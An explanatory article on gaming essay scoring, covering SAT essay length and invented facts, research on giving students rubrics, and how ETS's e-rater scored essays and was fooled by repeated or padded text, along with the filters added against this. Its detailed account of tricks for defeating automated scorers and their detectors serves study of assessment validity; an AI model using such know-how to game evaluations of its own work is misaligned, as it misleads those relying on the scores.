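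Les Perelman, then a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined all 54 graded sample essays that the College Board had made public, including 15 from a booklet for schools, 23 from its website and 16 from the training of scorers. Essays of about 100 words got a 1, essays of about 400 words got a 6, and scores in between rose almost in step with length. He told Winerip that anyone who graded by length without reading would "be right over 90 percent of the time". When Winerip held up an essay too far away to read, Perelman correctly guessed its score from its shape.

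These samples probably exaggerated the link between length and score. Test makers choose samples to illustrate each score clearly, while most real essays fall in the middle of the scale, where length distinguishes scores less well. UPI (2010) reported that Milo Beckman, a 14-year-old student in New York, found a strong link across 115 essays, but he relied on schoolmates to report their own line counts and scores.

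College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw answered Perelman in 2007 with *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, which used a much better sample of 2,820 essays from the first three test dates. They found a correlation of .62 between word count and score, so length accounted for 39 percent of the variance. They noted that this was well below what Perelman had claimed and in line with earlier studies. One essay of only 220 words had received 11 points out of 12. The link was still strong, however. Based on their figures, an extra 100 words went with about 1.3 more points on the 2-to-12 scale.

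Essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4 points, against 5.3 for the others. Adjusted for word count, the averages were 7.2 and 6.5. Readers may therefore have responded to how long an essay looked as well as to how much it contained, which would have favored large handwriting. Other differences between the two groups could also explain the gap.

Essays with five paragraphs had the highest average score, 7.7, compared with 5.6 for a single paragraph and 7.2 for six or more. But the number of paragraphs mattered little once Kobrin and colleagues controlled for word count. Not every essay with five paragraphs follows the formula, either. Essays with five paragraphs made up 23 percent of this sample, while the College Board later classified only 8 percent of SAT essays as following the five-paragraph form.

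### Invented facts and borrowed quotations

SAT scorers did not penalize factual errors that did not affect the quality of the writing. Their official guide gave the example of a student who calls *Anna Karenina* a play by the French author Joseph Conrad. In one essay that received a 6, the Civil War started with two shots in late 1862, when it actually began in early 1861 with a bombardment of some 4,000 shot and shells. The rule was defensible because students could not look anything up and the test was supposed to measure writing. But scorers also judged whether students chose appropriate evidence, and invented evidence could earn as much credit as real evidence.

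Perelman advised students to write as much as possible and to include plenty of facts, even made-up ones. According to Malady's *The SAT writing test teaches students how not to write*, he also told them to always use quotations, write "myriad" or "plethora" instead of "many", and replace "bad" with "egregious". WORLD's *Writes of passage* reports that an 18-year-old he coached scored 5 out of 6 with an essay that blamed the New Deal on economic competition with Russia. Applerouth, a tutor, took the test himself and, according to his *In Praise of Folly*, got a perfect score for an essay that said Picasso's *Guernica* depicted a Belgian civil war of 1847 and placed Bilbao in Mexico.

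These cases show that readers could give high scores to essays full of errors, but not how many points the tricks added. Nobody knows what the same writers would have scored without them, and a professional tutor would probably have done well anyway. Under the College Board's rules, students could save time by inventing an example instead of recalling a true one, although the Board told them that there were "no shortcuts" to success on the essay.

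### Do better writers simply write more?

Kobrin and colleagues defended the link between essay length and score by arguing that a writer needs a certain amount of space to develop a point of view. Able students may also write faster, in which case longer essays could get higher scores even if readers ignored length.

Perelman tested this defense by comparing writing tasks with different time limits. He combined College Board research, Beckman's figures and data from his own university's assessments. He also cited a study of essays for a psychology course. The correlations below are the square roots of the shares of variance he reported.

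| Time allowed | Variance in scores that length accounted for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40 to 60% | .63 to .77 |
| One hour | about 20% | about .45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | .32 or less |
| No time limit, at most 1,250 words | 1.7% | .13 |

Length hardly predicted scores on the slower tasks, so it is not a dependable sign of good writing. Why it predicted scores at 25 minutes remains unclear. Fast writers produce more under a tight time limit and may also be better writers, whereas nearly everyone can reach a suitable length in three days. A word limit also reduces variation in length, which lowers the correlation even if graders have the same preferences. The tasks differed in their students, topics and graders as well as in time.

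Perelman's comparison therefore does not refute the College Board's explanation for the timed essay, but it makes that explanation less reassuring. If able writers scored higher partly because they wrote faster, the test was measuring speed, which matters less in college papers that students can plan and revise. To test whether readers rewarded length itself, Kobrin and colleagues proposed giving them essays on the same topic, with the same examples, that differed only in length. Makers of automated scoring software, which could count every word, faced the same question about length.

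### The redesigned essay

Perelman proposed, in the Los Angeles Times' *New SAT*, a test of two substantial essays written over the course of a day and graded by high school and college teachers working together. He thought the only way to coach students for such a test would be to teach them to write. In July 2012 David Coleman, soon to become president of the College Board, invited him to a meeting in Manhattan, according to a magazine article excerpted in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Derek Briggs cited in New York Times Magazine for SAT prep research* (2014).

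The College Board announced a new essay in March 2014 and introduced it in 2016. The essay became optional and the time doubled to 50 minutes, according to ISM's *The New SAT Exam* (2014). Students now analyzed how an author built an argument in a supplied passage, which made it harder to prepare examples in advance. FairTest, an organization critical of the SAT, told Education Week (2014) that the redesigned test as a whole was still susceptible to expensive coaching.

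The College Board also replaced the holistic score with separate ratings from 1 to 4 for reading, analysis and writing, with no official total. *SAT Essay Scores Explained*, by the test preparation company Compass Prep, found that 80 percent of all ratings were 2s or 3s, but that a third of readers' ratings for analysis were 1s. Readers evidently gave low analysis ratings to some essays whose prose they found acceptable, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

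Two-thirds of schools planned neither to require nor to recommend the new SAT essay, according to a survey reported in THE Journal's *SAT Essay Losing Steam Among Admissions Officers* (2015). The University of Pennsylvania dropped its requirement after concluding that the old essay had been the least predictive part of the writing section. The new essay may have deserved more interest, since a 2019 College Board study found that, for several groups of students, its scores improved predictions of performance in college English and writing classes by more than 30 percent over high school grades and the SAT's verbal score. The College Board later dropped the essay anyway (The Hechinger Report, *College Board research at odds with axing SAT essay*).

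## Whether giving students the rubric improves their writing, 1999 to the present

Many teachers hand out rubrics even when they aren't preparing students for an outside examination, hoping that students will write better if they read the criteria before they start. By 2000, American educators were recommending "instructional rubrics," one- or two-page documents that describe strong and weak work in language students can follow and that students can use to check their own drafts. Critics expected students to supply whatever the criteria named and neglect the rest. A rubric given out in advance teaches students what good writing involves but also shows them what earns points, so higher scores afterward could reflect either better writing or closer attention to the scoring criteria.

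### Andrade's experiment with eighth graders

*The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write* (Andrade, 2001) describes an early controlled test with 242 eighth graders in nine classes at two Southern California schools during the 1996-97 school year. Students wrote three essays about a month apart, each in two drafts. Some classes received a rubric before each first draft, with less than 40 minutes of explanation, and the others did not. Andrade and three assistants, none of whom had a background in research or writing, rated the essays from 1 to 4 on each criterion and averaged the ratings. The estimates below adjust for differences in students' earlier grades and test scores.

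| Essay | Number scored | Estimated effect of having the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay | 106 | 0.00 |
| Autobiographical journey | 37 | +0.49 |
| Historical fiction or personal challenge | 160 | +0.12 for boys, −0.31 for girls |

The gain on the second essay is about a sixth of the distance from the lowest score to the highest, which would be a good result for 40 minutes of class time. But the comparison is between only 26 students with the rubric and 11 without. Those 11 were all in one teacher's class, so some of the gain may reflect a difference between teachers. The apparent harm to girls on the third essay is also uncertain, because the difference between boys and girls was not statistically significant (p = .08) and teachers reported that students were rushing to meet graduation requirements at the time.

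The rubrics had a clearer effect on what students knew. About three weeks after the last essay, Andrade asked students how teachers decide whether work is excellent or very good. At one school, students who had used the rubrics named eleven rubric criteria that nobody in the control group mentioned. One wrote that an A paper would have "a lot of good expressions and big words". A rubric at that school had asked for words that were "striking but natural", and the student had kept the first requirement, which is easier to meet, but not the second.

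This knowledge did not raise scores overall on two of the three essays, although the scorers used the same criteria. The result suggests that students can know what earns points and still be unable to produce it, which weakens the arguments of both critics and enthusiasts.

Andrade's later studies gave students more help in using the rubric. *College Students' Use of a Writing Rubric* (Covill, 2012) summarizes a 2003 experiment in which some seventh and eighth graders learned to assess their own writing with a rubric and others only received one. On the first of two papers, the extra help improved the girls' writing but not the boys'. A 2009 study of younger students found that using a rubric raised girls' confidence in their writing, but the researchers did not assess the writing.

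In a typical self-assessment exercise, students underline a phrase in the rubric, such as "clearly states an opinion", then underline the place in their draft that satisfies it. If they cannot find one, they make a note to add what is missing. The exercise can reveal gaps in an argument. It also trains students to make the text that meets each criterion easy for a scorer to find.

### The average effect in 21 studies

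Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy*, combined 54 results from 21 controlled studies of academic performance on writing and other tasks. On average, the rubric groups scored 0.57 standard deviations higher than the control groups.

Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. Panadero and colleagues therefore calculated corrected average effects of 0.45 for moderate publication bias and 0.33 for severe bias. They considered 0.45 more likely. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 would put the average student with a rubric above about two-thirds of students without one.

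The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular classroom. Before correction for bias, a new study's result would be expected to fall between −0.56 and 1.70, anywhere from a sizable loss to a very large gain. Neither the number of criteria nor the number of performance levels explained the variation. Panadero and colleagues concluded that researchers should now ask under what circumstances rubrics work, and complained that many studies gave few details of how teachers and students had used them.

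The meta-analysis also could not separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of other help. All the studies of academic performance included self-assessment or peer assessment, and many added feedback or model assignments. A teacher who only attaches a rubric to an assignment has little reason to expect a gain of 0.45. Andrade's experiment, which came closer to that situation, produced one gain in three attempts.

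### Better writing or better matching

Researchers often score the outcome with the rubric they gave to the students. The gain they report then has two parts:

gain in score = gain in quality + gain from matching the criteria.

The second part is credit that a reader who had never seen the rubric would not give, and a total score cannot show the size of that credit.

On Andrade's second essay, students could raise their scores considerably by matching the rubric's descriptions. The rubric had seven criteria, so moving up one level on one criterion raised the average by a seventh of a point. For feelings and insights, the description of a 4 differed from that of a 3 only in adding that the writer "draws a general lesson" from the journey. An essay that described characters without showing how they spoke fit a 2, and one that also used dialogue fit a 3. An essay with fewer than five paragraphs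 could get no more than a 2 for organization. A student who added a closing lesson, a line of dialogue and a paragraph break might gain three levels without telling the story any better. That would raise the average by 0.43 points, compared with an estimated effect of 0.49 from giving students the rubric.

Andrade observed that some students did write this way, usually with minimal dialogue and often with a lesson tacked onto the end. One essay concluded with the "valuable lesson" that you should never do anything you are going to get in trouble for. Andrade called some of these attempts "clunky" but thought the students were learning about writing from them. That may be true, since a writer's first attempt at dialogue is often clumsy. Students in the rubric group also paid more attention to the purpose of the journey and to action, which are harder to add at the last minute. We can't tell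 from the average score how much of the gain came from each kind of change.

Panadero and colleagues acknowledge in the conclusion of their meta-analysis that rubrics are also used to measure the improvement, which may enlarge the effect. They tested eleven possible explanations for the variation in results, but not whether scorers used the rubric the students had been given, so the meta-analysis does not resolve the problem. They also rated the quality of each study, giving more credit for validated tests than for classroom tasks, and found no clear link between quality and effect size. This is only mildly reassuring, because the type of test was just one of seven items in the quality rating.

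Covill came closer to measuring writing quality separately from the rubric. She randomly assigned 56 students in her college psychology course to assess their drafts with an eleven-criterion rubric, a five-criterion rubric, or an open-ended form that asked for the paper's three strongest aspects and three they wished were better. She and a second rater, who did not know the purpose of the study, then gave each final paper a single letter grade for overall quality. Converted to numbers, the grades averaged 78 with the long rubric, 80.5 with the short one and 78 with the open-ended form. Chance could easily produce differences this small.

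Students with the long rubric agreed more strongly than those with the open-ended form that assessing their drafts had helped them write better, but their papers were no better. Surveys in which students praise rubrics are therefore weak evidence that their writing improved.

Covill's result is not strong evidence against rubrics either. With 18 or 19 students in each group, the study would probably have missed an effect of 0.45. All the students assessed their own work, so the study compared two methods of self-assessment. The holistic grades were not fully independent of the rubric, since the raters considered the long rubric's criteria when they discussed quality. And 59 percent of the students said that teachers had usually or always given them rubrics, so many may already have known what they would have learned from the rubric.

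Covill also describes a study of 83 veterinary students whose instructors scored six assignments with the same rubric. Scores on four of six criteria rose between the first and second assignments, but after that only the use of medical terminology improved. The students may have quickly discovered what their instructors wanted. They may also have benefited from practice or from knowing more about the subject. The study had no comparison group to separate these explanations.

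A better design would score the same essays twice, once using the taught rubric and once by readers who had never seen it. If only the first score rose, students had probably just learned to match the rubric, although general readers might overlook a real gain in a narrow skill. Researchers could also set a new task without a rubric a few months later to see whether students had kept anything they could use elsewhere.

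### Torrance on compliance with criteria

The critics had less experimental evidence than the supporters. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 93 passages from 27 publications. They judged that, with few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was "neither direct nor strong", and that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Campbell and Bokhove, in *Revitalising rubrics*, set out their replies to the main arguments.

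Harry Torrance's argument came from a large study of education and training after age 16 in England and Wales. For *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress* (2005), Torrance, Colley and colleagues interviewed 237 learners and 95 people who ran or carried out assessments. Clear criteria had helped more learners stay in their courses and earn awards. Tutors knew exactly what learners had to show, so they coached them for exams, had them redraft assignments and asked leading questions while observing them at work. Torrance and colleagues agreed that this made learners more likely to succeed, but questioned what they were succeeding at.

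In *Assessment as learning*, Torrance (2007) concluded that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning. *A study of BTEC National assessment practice in a college*, a thesis about engineering courses for a British vocational qualification, supports this account. The department believed that all its students should pass, and students could revise the same piece of work several times. Students can learn well from repeated revision, but a tutor can also keep pointing out what is missing until the student supplies it.

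Panadero and Jonsson replied that most research shows that students use rubrics to understand expectations, manage their own learning and perform better. They expected some students to work strategically when an assessment has serious consequences, and they blamed the stakes for this.

Torrance had already granted that clear criteria helped people meet the criteria, so evidence of better performance does not refute him. He asked whether they learned anything else, and that cannot be determined from studies that score the outcome with the taught rubric. The point about stakes is stronger, because Torrance and colleagues themselves wrote that pressure for accountability ultimately drove the behavior they described. Their study also had no comparison group working toward the same awards without explicit criteria, so it cannot show how much of the compliance came from the criteria and how much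 from colleges' need for passes.

### Sadler on qualities that cannot be listed

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that criteria fixed in advance cannot represent the full complexity of a judgment about quality, because no list is complete and some qualities are hard to put into words. A teacher might find an essay lifeless even though it rates highly on every line of the rubric, or see a strength in another that nobody had thought to list. This objection would apply even if no student tried to exploit the criteria. Sadler concluded that grading by explicit criteria can distort grades and that holistic judgment deserved further study.

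Panadero and Jonsson replied that Sadler's evidence was mainly anecdotal. This is a fair objection to any claim about how often grades go wrong, but a weaker one to the claim that lists of criteria are incomplete, because a single convincing example is enough to show that a particular rubric has left something out.

Campbell and Bokhove also cite a 2011 study of British university markers, who tended to form an overall judgment and turn to the criteria afterward. If this is common, rubrics may distort grades less than Sadler feared, because a strength the rubric omits can still influence the mark. But the published rubric is then an inaccurate description of how teachers grade, and a student who met every criterion but received a mediocre mark would have good reason to complain.

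### Kohn and Wilson on narrowed writing

Kohn, who had taken up Mabry's criticism of standardized scoring, also worried that rubrics distract writers. He argued that students who keep checking how well they are doing think less about what they are doing. Maja Wilson, a high school English teacher whose book on rubrics appeared in 2006, thought rubrics were appealing because they were expected to make grading quicker, more objective and more focused. But she thought this focus kept teachers from responding to what a student had written.

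*Following the “Breadcrumbs” from Committee to Classroom*, a chapter about rubrics at two American colleges, argues further that a teacher who begins with the criteria sees less of the essay, and that adding a criterion for innovation only makes the teacher decide how much innovation is "proficient". At one of the colleges, a faculty member sent colleagues a "rubric" that prescribed a form by assigning points to each paragraph of a five-paragraph essay. At the other, a professor told senior students that a paper without an argument could earn no higher than a C, which left the form open but prevented students from making up for a missing argument with good marks elsewhere. How much a rubric narrows writing therefore depends heavily on what its criteria require.

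Panadero and Jonsson blamed high stakes here too, and argued that standardization matters less when teachers use rubrics to help students improve. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a low-stakes rubric can also teach a formula if it describes one. Andrade designed her rubrics for learning, but they still required at least five paragraphs for a story about a journey. Three students at one school later named length or five paragraphs as something teachers look for.

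Critics have not shown that giving students a rubric usually makes their essays more alike. Neither Andrade nor Covill measured how similar the essays were, which would have tested the claim directly. *Transparency in Assessment* (2019), a collection of research on explicit criteria, reports some signs that students given such criteria focus more on performance than on learning. It also reports that most fears about sharing criteria are based on individual experience and anecdote.

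### What to tell students

Teachers have to decide what to disclose before better experiments are available. The case for disclosing a criterion is strongest when it describes something students are able to do but do not think of doing. Andrade's rubric for persuasive essays included a criterion for considering reasons against the writer's claim, because research suggested that people often fail to look for opposing arguments even though they can. A student who reads that criterion may add an objection and answer it, which improves the essay for almost any reader.

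Some students do not know what teachers want. One boy who had not been given a rubric told Andrade that teachers "know the qualifications" and that students who have all of them get an A, but he did not name any. Withholding the criteria from such a student does little to prevent gaming, and it favors classmates who have learned the expectations from parents, tutors or earlier teachers. Grant Wiggins, an influential advocate of sharing rubrics, opposed secrecy in assessment on moral grounds.

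Every student given the rubric also learns what they can ignore. If a rubric has a line for punctuation and none for factual accuracy, a student with ten minutes left has a reason to check the commas but not the dates. Without the rubric, that student might have checked both. Students who already write well lose the most, because they learn little from the criteria and may stop doing things that earn no points.

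Teachers can reduce this drawback by choosing criteria that are hard to satisfy superficially. Campbell and Bokhove cite examples from the assessment researcher Susan Brookhart, such as asking for "a variety of relevant, credible sources" instead of three sources, and for a compelling thesis instead of five paragraphs. Such criteria are also harder to apply consistently.

Campbell and Bokhove also suggest a "disappearing rubric". The teacher starts the year with a full set of criteria that applies to many tasks, then removes criteria as students absorb them. Beginners get guidance when they need it most, and the teacher can see from later essays whether students still answer objections when the rubric no longer tells them to.

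## How e-rater scored essays and how invited writers fooled it, 1999 to 2006

The scoring software of the 1990s could not judge whether a source was credible or a thesis compelling, so criteria that asked for these qualities were not hard to satisfy superficially. In 1999 ETS began scoring essays with its program e-rater. On the GMAT, an admission test for business schools, one human reader also scored every essay. ETS also used e-rater in Criterion, a website that gives students a score and comments on their writing within seconds, with no human reader. Criterion had more than 500,000 subscribers by 2006.

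### From text to score

The first version of e-rater drew on more than 60 features. For each essay question, a statistical procedure picked the features that best predicted human scores on a set of sample essays. A feature that strongly raised scores on one question could therefore lower them or have no effect on another. Such models were hard to explain to users. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) described a replacement with ten features that kept the same meaning across questions.

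| Feature | What the software measured | Average share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | How many parts of a five-paragraph essay were present | At least 20% |
| Development | The average length of the essay's parts | At least 10% |
| Grammar, usage and mechanics (three features) | Errors of each kind, relative to the number of words | Under 10% each |
| Style | Faults such as overused words and very long or short sentences, relative to the number of words | Under 10% |
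| Vocabulary | How rare the words were | Under 10% |
| Word length | Average number of letters in a word | Under 10% |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Similarity to the words in essays that human readers had already scored | 15% together |

To find grammatical errors, the software looked at pairs of neighboring words and their parts of speech. It flagged pairs that were much rarer in a large collection of edited text than chance would predict. Long essays contain more errors simply because they contain more words, so ETS divided the count by the length of the essay:

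error measure = log((errors + 1) / words).

The added 1 was there because many essays have no errors of a given kind, and the logarithm of zero does not exist.

E-rater measured topic vocabulary by comparing the words in a new essay with those in sample essays at each score from 1 to 6, giving more weight to words that appeared in fewer essays. One feature recorded which score level the new essay most resembled, and another recorded how closely it resembled the best essays. Both depend on the relative frequency of words, so an essay can resemble the best ones in vocabulary without making any of their arguments.

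The engine then standardized each feature, which means that it expressed the essay's value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. The score was a weighted sum:

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀).

Each z is a standardized feature and each w is its weight. ETS could find the weights by linear regression on human scores, as Page had done for Project Essay Grade in the 1960s, or let experts set them. Regression tends to produce scores that bunch closer to the average than human scores do. ETS therefore chose a and b so that the machine's scores had the same average and spread as a single human reader's. The engine then rounded each result to a whole number on the test's scale.

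Attali and Burstein found that one fixed set of weights predicted human scores about as well as weights fitted separately to each testing program. Using fixed weights made scores easier to explain. It also made coaching students easier than it would be for an engine with Page's 30 or 40 variables, because a teacher could explain ten features in a lesson and tell students which two mattered most.

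### How length entered the score

The organization feature compared each essay with a model that had an introduction, three body paragraphs and a conclusion. Each body paragraph was supposed to contain a main point and a supporting idea. If the introduction and conclusion count as one unit each, the full model has eight units:

1 introduction + 3 main points + 3 supporting ideas + 1 conclusion = 8.

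An essay's organization score fell if it lacked an expected unit, such as one of the three main points, but did not rise if it had a fourth main point. The software identified the units using patterns learned from essays that people had labeled by hand. The scoring formula now included the five-paragraph form that American teachers had taught for state tests, though Attali and Burstein described scoring essays this way as only one possible use of the labels.

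Attali and Burstein knew that length was a problem. They noted that a program that looked at nothing except length could agree with human readers almost as well as the readers agreed with each other, and that such a program would clearly not be valid. They took "great care" to choose features that were relatively independent of length. Yet the two features with the largest weights, organization and development, together come close to measuring it:

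words in the essay = number of units × average words per unit.

The organization score rose with the number of units, up to the number in the full model, and the development score rose with their average length. In the scoring model for seventh graders, organization had 33 percent of the weight and development had 20 percent, so more than half the weight went to features a student could raise by writing more. Grammar had only 2 percent, but the weights varied by program, and in sixth grade it had 12 percent.

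In Rethinking Schools' *Apologies to Sandra Cisneros*, a high school writing teacher entered "My Name", a short literary piece by Cisneros, into Criterion, which flagged sentence fragments, repeated words, and problems with organization and development. Following Criterion's handbook, the teacher added background, a thesis statement, topic sentences and a conclusion. The new version had five paragraphs and 270 more words, and it avoided most of the criticism. The teacher thought it ridiculous even to ask whether it was better than the original.

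This test was unfair in one respect, because ETS had designed the organization feature for persuasive and informative essays. But ETS also claimed that Criterion could respond to narrative and descriptive writing. The teacher does not report a score for either version, so the exercise shows the advice students received, but not how many points they would gain by following it.

### An essay pasted twice

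A small invented model shows what happens to a formula of this kind when a student pastes in the same essay a second time. It uses four features:

score = −1 + 0.5u + 0.02L − 0.2e + 0.3w.

Here u is how many of the eight expected units the essay contains, L is the average number of words per unit, e is the number of errors per 100 words, and w is the average number of letters per word. The student's original essay has an introduction, one main point, one supporting idea and a conclusion.

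| | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Units in the text | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Units that count (u) | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Words per unit (L) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors per 100 words (e) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Letters per word (w) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Predicted score | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Rounded score | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The second copy doubles the number of units. Its introduction and conclusion fill no gap in the model, but its main point and supporting idea do, because the formula counts them as new even though they repeat the first ones. Error rates and vocabulary are unchanged. The student gains a point for each of the first two pastes and nothing for a third, since all eight units are already in place. A student who had written a complete five-paragraph essay would gain nothing from pasting, so in this model the trick helps weak writers most.

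In version 2 of e-rater, each added copy of an essay's text would slightly improve the error measures, because the formula added 1 to the number of errors. A 200-word essay with four errors has a rate of 5/200, or .025, before the logarithm, and two copies have a rate of 9/400, or .0225. If the essay has no errors, doubling it halves the rate. The topic vocabulary features would stay the same, because doubling an essay doesn't change the proportions of its words. The style feature penalized overused words, so it could offset some of the gain, but it had little weight.

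### The invitation to fool the engine

Critics had long objected that automated scoring would work only on essays written in good faith. As of 2006, Attali and Burstein knew of one published study that had tested this directly. ETS ran the study on the first generation of e-rater, and Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) reported the results in *Stumping E-Rater*. Two of the researchers, Burstein and Chodorow, had helped develop e-rater.

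The researchers invited writing experts and others to answer questions from the GRE. Twenty-seven people took part, including undergraduates, graduate students, professors of linguistics and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. The researchers told them about e-rater's general approach, its techniques and the particular cue words it looked for. For each of two questions, they asked each writer for one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, with an explanation of why the trick should work.

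The writers submitted 63 essays. Two trained readers scored each one on the GRE's six-point scale, with a 0 for essays that did not address the question. The readers knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer was attempting. Powers and colleagues counted an e-rater score as too high or too low when it differed from the average of the two readers' scores.

| | Two human readers | e-rater and a human reader |
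|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 52% | about 34% |
| Agreement within one point | 92% | about 65% |
| Correlation | .82 | .42 with one reader, .37 with the other |

The engine did much better on ordinary essays. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) tested a later version on GRE essays about general issues. Its scores correlated .79 with a human reader's, while two human readers' scores correlated .74 with each other. Some of the difference between the trick essays and the ordinary ones may come from improvements to the engine. But the human readers in the 2001 study readily agreed on the trick essays, so those essays were not simply hard to score.

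### Which tricks worked

The invited writers predicted that e-rater would overrate 30 of the essays, and it overrated 26 of them. Six of those scores were only half a point above the human average, which could easily be chance. Twelve were too high by one to one and a half points, five by two to three points, and three by three points or more, which can separate a weak essay from an excellent one on a six-point scale.

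The writers were much less successful at getting e-rater to underrate essays than to overrate them. Of the 24 essays they expected it to underrate, it underrated only 10, 4 of them by half a point, which is no better than guessing. Capable writers may find it harder to write a good essay with few of the features e-rater counts than a bad essay with many of them.

Two tricks produced the largest scoring errors. The most successful was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. In the other, the writer repeated one paragraph but reworded the first sentence, replaced a few key words and reordered the remaining sentences. A careful human reader would notice either trick on the first page, but an engine that adds up features would treat the second copy the same way as the first.

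E-rater gave other writers too much credit for essays that rambled, missed the point or used faulty logic, as long as they included relevant words and complex sentences. A bibliography from the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) mentions essays that repeated phrases from the question without analyzing it. E-rater also gave too little credit to essays with subtle transitions or literary allusions. It could not count a transition that had no obvious connecting word.

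These results cannot show how often real test takers would fool e-rater. The writers had a description of how it worked, many were experts, and nothing depended on their scores. Readers who knew the study's purpose may also have been more alert to tricks than usual. But the study showed that people given a few pages of explanation could get scores much higher than they deserved, at a time when e-rater was already scoring a real admission test. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail to evaluate essays accurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test.

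Repetition also worked for a schoolboy with no training in linguistics. According to FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams*, Zachary VanDerwerker, a pupil in Virginia, had to describe his school for people who had never seen it. He repeated "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked" through eight identical paragraphs and received a 4, the highest score. His mother then pasted in the opening of a Stephen King story as an answer to a question about friendship. It got a 3, which rose to a 4 when she pasted the passage in twice.

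FairTest gives no date for these tests and says only that ETS developed the software. It may have been e-rater, but the account does not confirm this or identify the version the school used. Neither FairTest nor the mother, a leading campaigner for changes to testing in Virginia, was a neutral observer. Still, the Stephen King passage is a useful comparison because it repeats the invented example above on a real scoring engine, changing only the number of copies.

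### Advisories for repetition and off-topic text

ETS responded by adding filters to e-rater. Some detected essays that repeated substantive words too often, and others detected essays that shared very little vocabulary with the question. These flags, called advisories, warn the testing program that an answer looks abnormal and that its machine score should not be trusted. Powers and colleagues reported in 2014 that later versions of e-rater sent essays flagged for the kind of repetition found in the study straight to human raters, without a machine score.

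Off-topic essays were harder to define. Higgins, Burstein and Attali (2006), in *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data*, described several kinds that students submitted to Criterion. Some students wrote almost nothing, typed gibberish or copied out the question. Some pasted in a good essay on the wrong subject, perhaps by accident. Most often, students wrote irrelevant musings because they were bored or annoyed. One test taker began "Dear Computer!", explained that her school did not require this part of the test, and hoped the software would not be offended by her laziness.

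The method Criterion was using compared the words of a new essay with those of the question and of 200 to 300 scored essays on the same topic. It flagged an essay when both similarities were unusual enough. A newer method gave each word a weight:

weight = √(S × (1 − G)).

S is the share of essays on the assigned topic that use the word, and G is the share of essays across many topics that use it. If 64 percent of essays on the assigned topic use a word and essays on other topics never do, its weight is √.64, or .8. If 64 percent of essays on other topics also use it, its weight drops to √(.64 × .36), or .48. An essay with a low average weight is probably off topic.

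Both methods needed scored essays on the topic, which did not exist for questions that teachers wrote themselves in Criterion. Higgins and colleagues therefore developed a third method with two parts. One part compared the essay with the assigned question and 34 others, and accepted it if the assigned question was among the ten most similar. The other part looked for essays written in bad faith, using the essay's length, the variety of its words, its overlap with the question, and signs that the student was addressing someone, such as "hello" or "thanks".

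| Method | Proper essays wrongly flagged | Bad-faith essays missed | Essays on the wrong topic missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use in Criterion | 5.0% | 30.0% | 38.0% |
| Newer word weights | 4.7% | 16.8% | 28.2% |
| No scored essays on the topic needed | 6.8 to 9.6% | 25.7% | 22.9% |

Even the newer word weights missed about one bad-faith essay in six. False flags were a more serious problem than their low rate suggests, because most students write on the topic. If 100 of 10,000 essays were in bad faith, the newer weights would catch about 83 of them but also flag about 465 proper essays, so only 15 percent of the flags would be correct. Higgins and colleagues considered wrongly accusing a student worse than missing an off-topic essay. For the method with the most false alarms, they suggested asking students to confirm that they had submitted the right essay instead of rejecting the essay.

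These detectors dealt mainly with students who were not trying to get a good score, since a student who wanted one would stay on topic. A detector that checks only the topic would miss an essay pasted twice, because the repetition leaves the average word weight unchanged. The separate filter for repeated words was more likely to catch that trick. Neither kind of filter had an obvious way to catch the rambling essays from the 2001 study, whose writers used relevant words and had no need to repeat themselves.

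### A human reader alongside the machine

ETS also protected against gaming by keeping a human reader involved. How much this helped depended on how the testing program used the engine's score. Suppose a human gives an essay a 2 and the engine gives it a 5. If the program averages the two, the writer gets 3.5 and keeps half of the undeserved gain. If the program uses the engine only to check the human, the gap is a reason to send the essay to another reader, and the writer gains nothing unless that reader is fooled too.

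ETS proposed using e-rater as quality control, with the reported score always based on human readers. It began using e-rater in scoring GRE essays in 2008. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a "check score" model of this kind, in which the testing program compares the engine's score with the human one.

Repeated paragraphs would rarely fool a human reader, but the scoring of the SAT essay suggested that invented facts and extra length might. Powers and colleagues could not detect tricks that also fooled human readers in their 2001 study, because they measured undeserved scores against the average human score.

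Criterion did not have this protection, because it gave students their scores immediately, without a human reader. Little depended on any one score, but a student could quickly learn which changes raised it by revising an essay and resubmitting it.

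## Computer-generated nonsense essays and the test maker's reply, 2012 to 2020

ETS kept human readers on the GRE, but groups of American states planning new tests wanted to know how far software could replace human readers. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation paid for a public comparison, which two of these groups supported, according to Education Week (2012). Nine vendors, including ETS and Pearson, trained their scoring engines on student essays from six states, then used them to score 4,343 more. In April 2012, Mark Shermis of the University of Akron and the data scientist Ben Hamner announced that automated scoring could produce "scores similar to human scores". In a press release, the university claimed "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

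### Nine engines against two readers

Perelman attacked the study at a convention of writing teachers, whom Inside Higher Ed expected to be "a friendly crowd". *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024) gives his objections in full. He pointed out that many of the essays were hardly essays, since the average answer in five of the eight sets was between 99 and 173 words long and the organizers had removed all the paragraph breaks.

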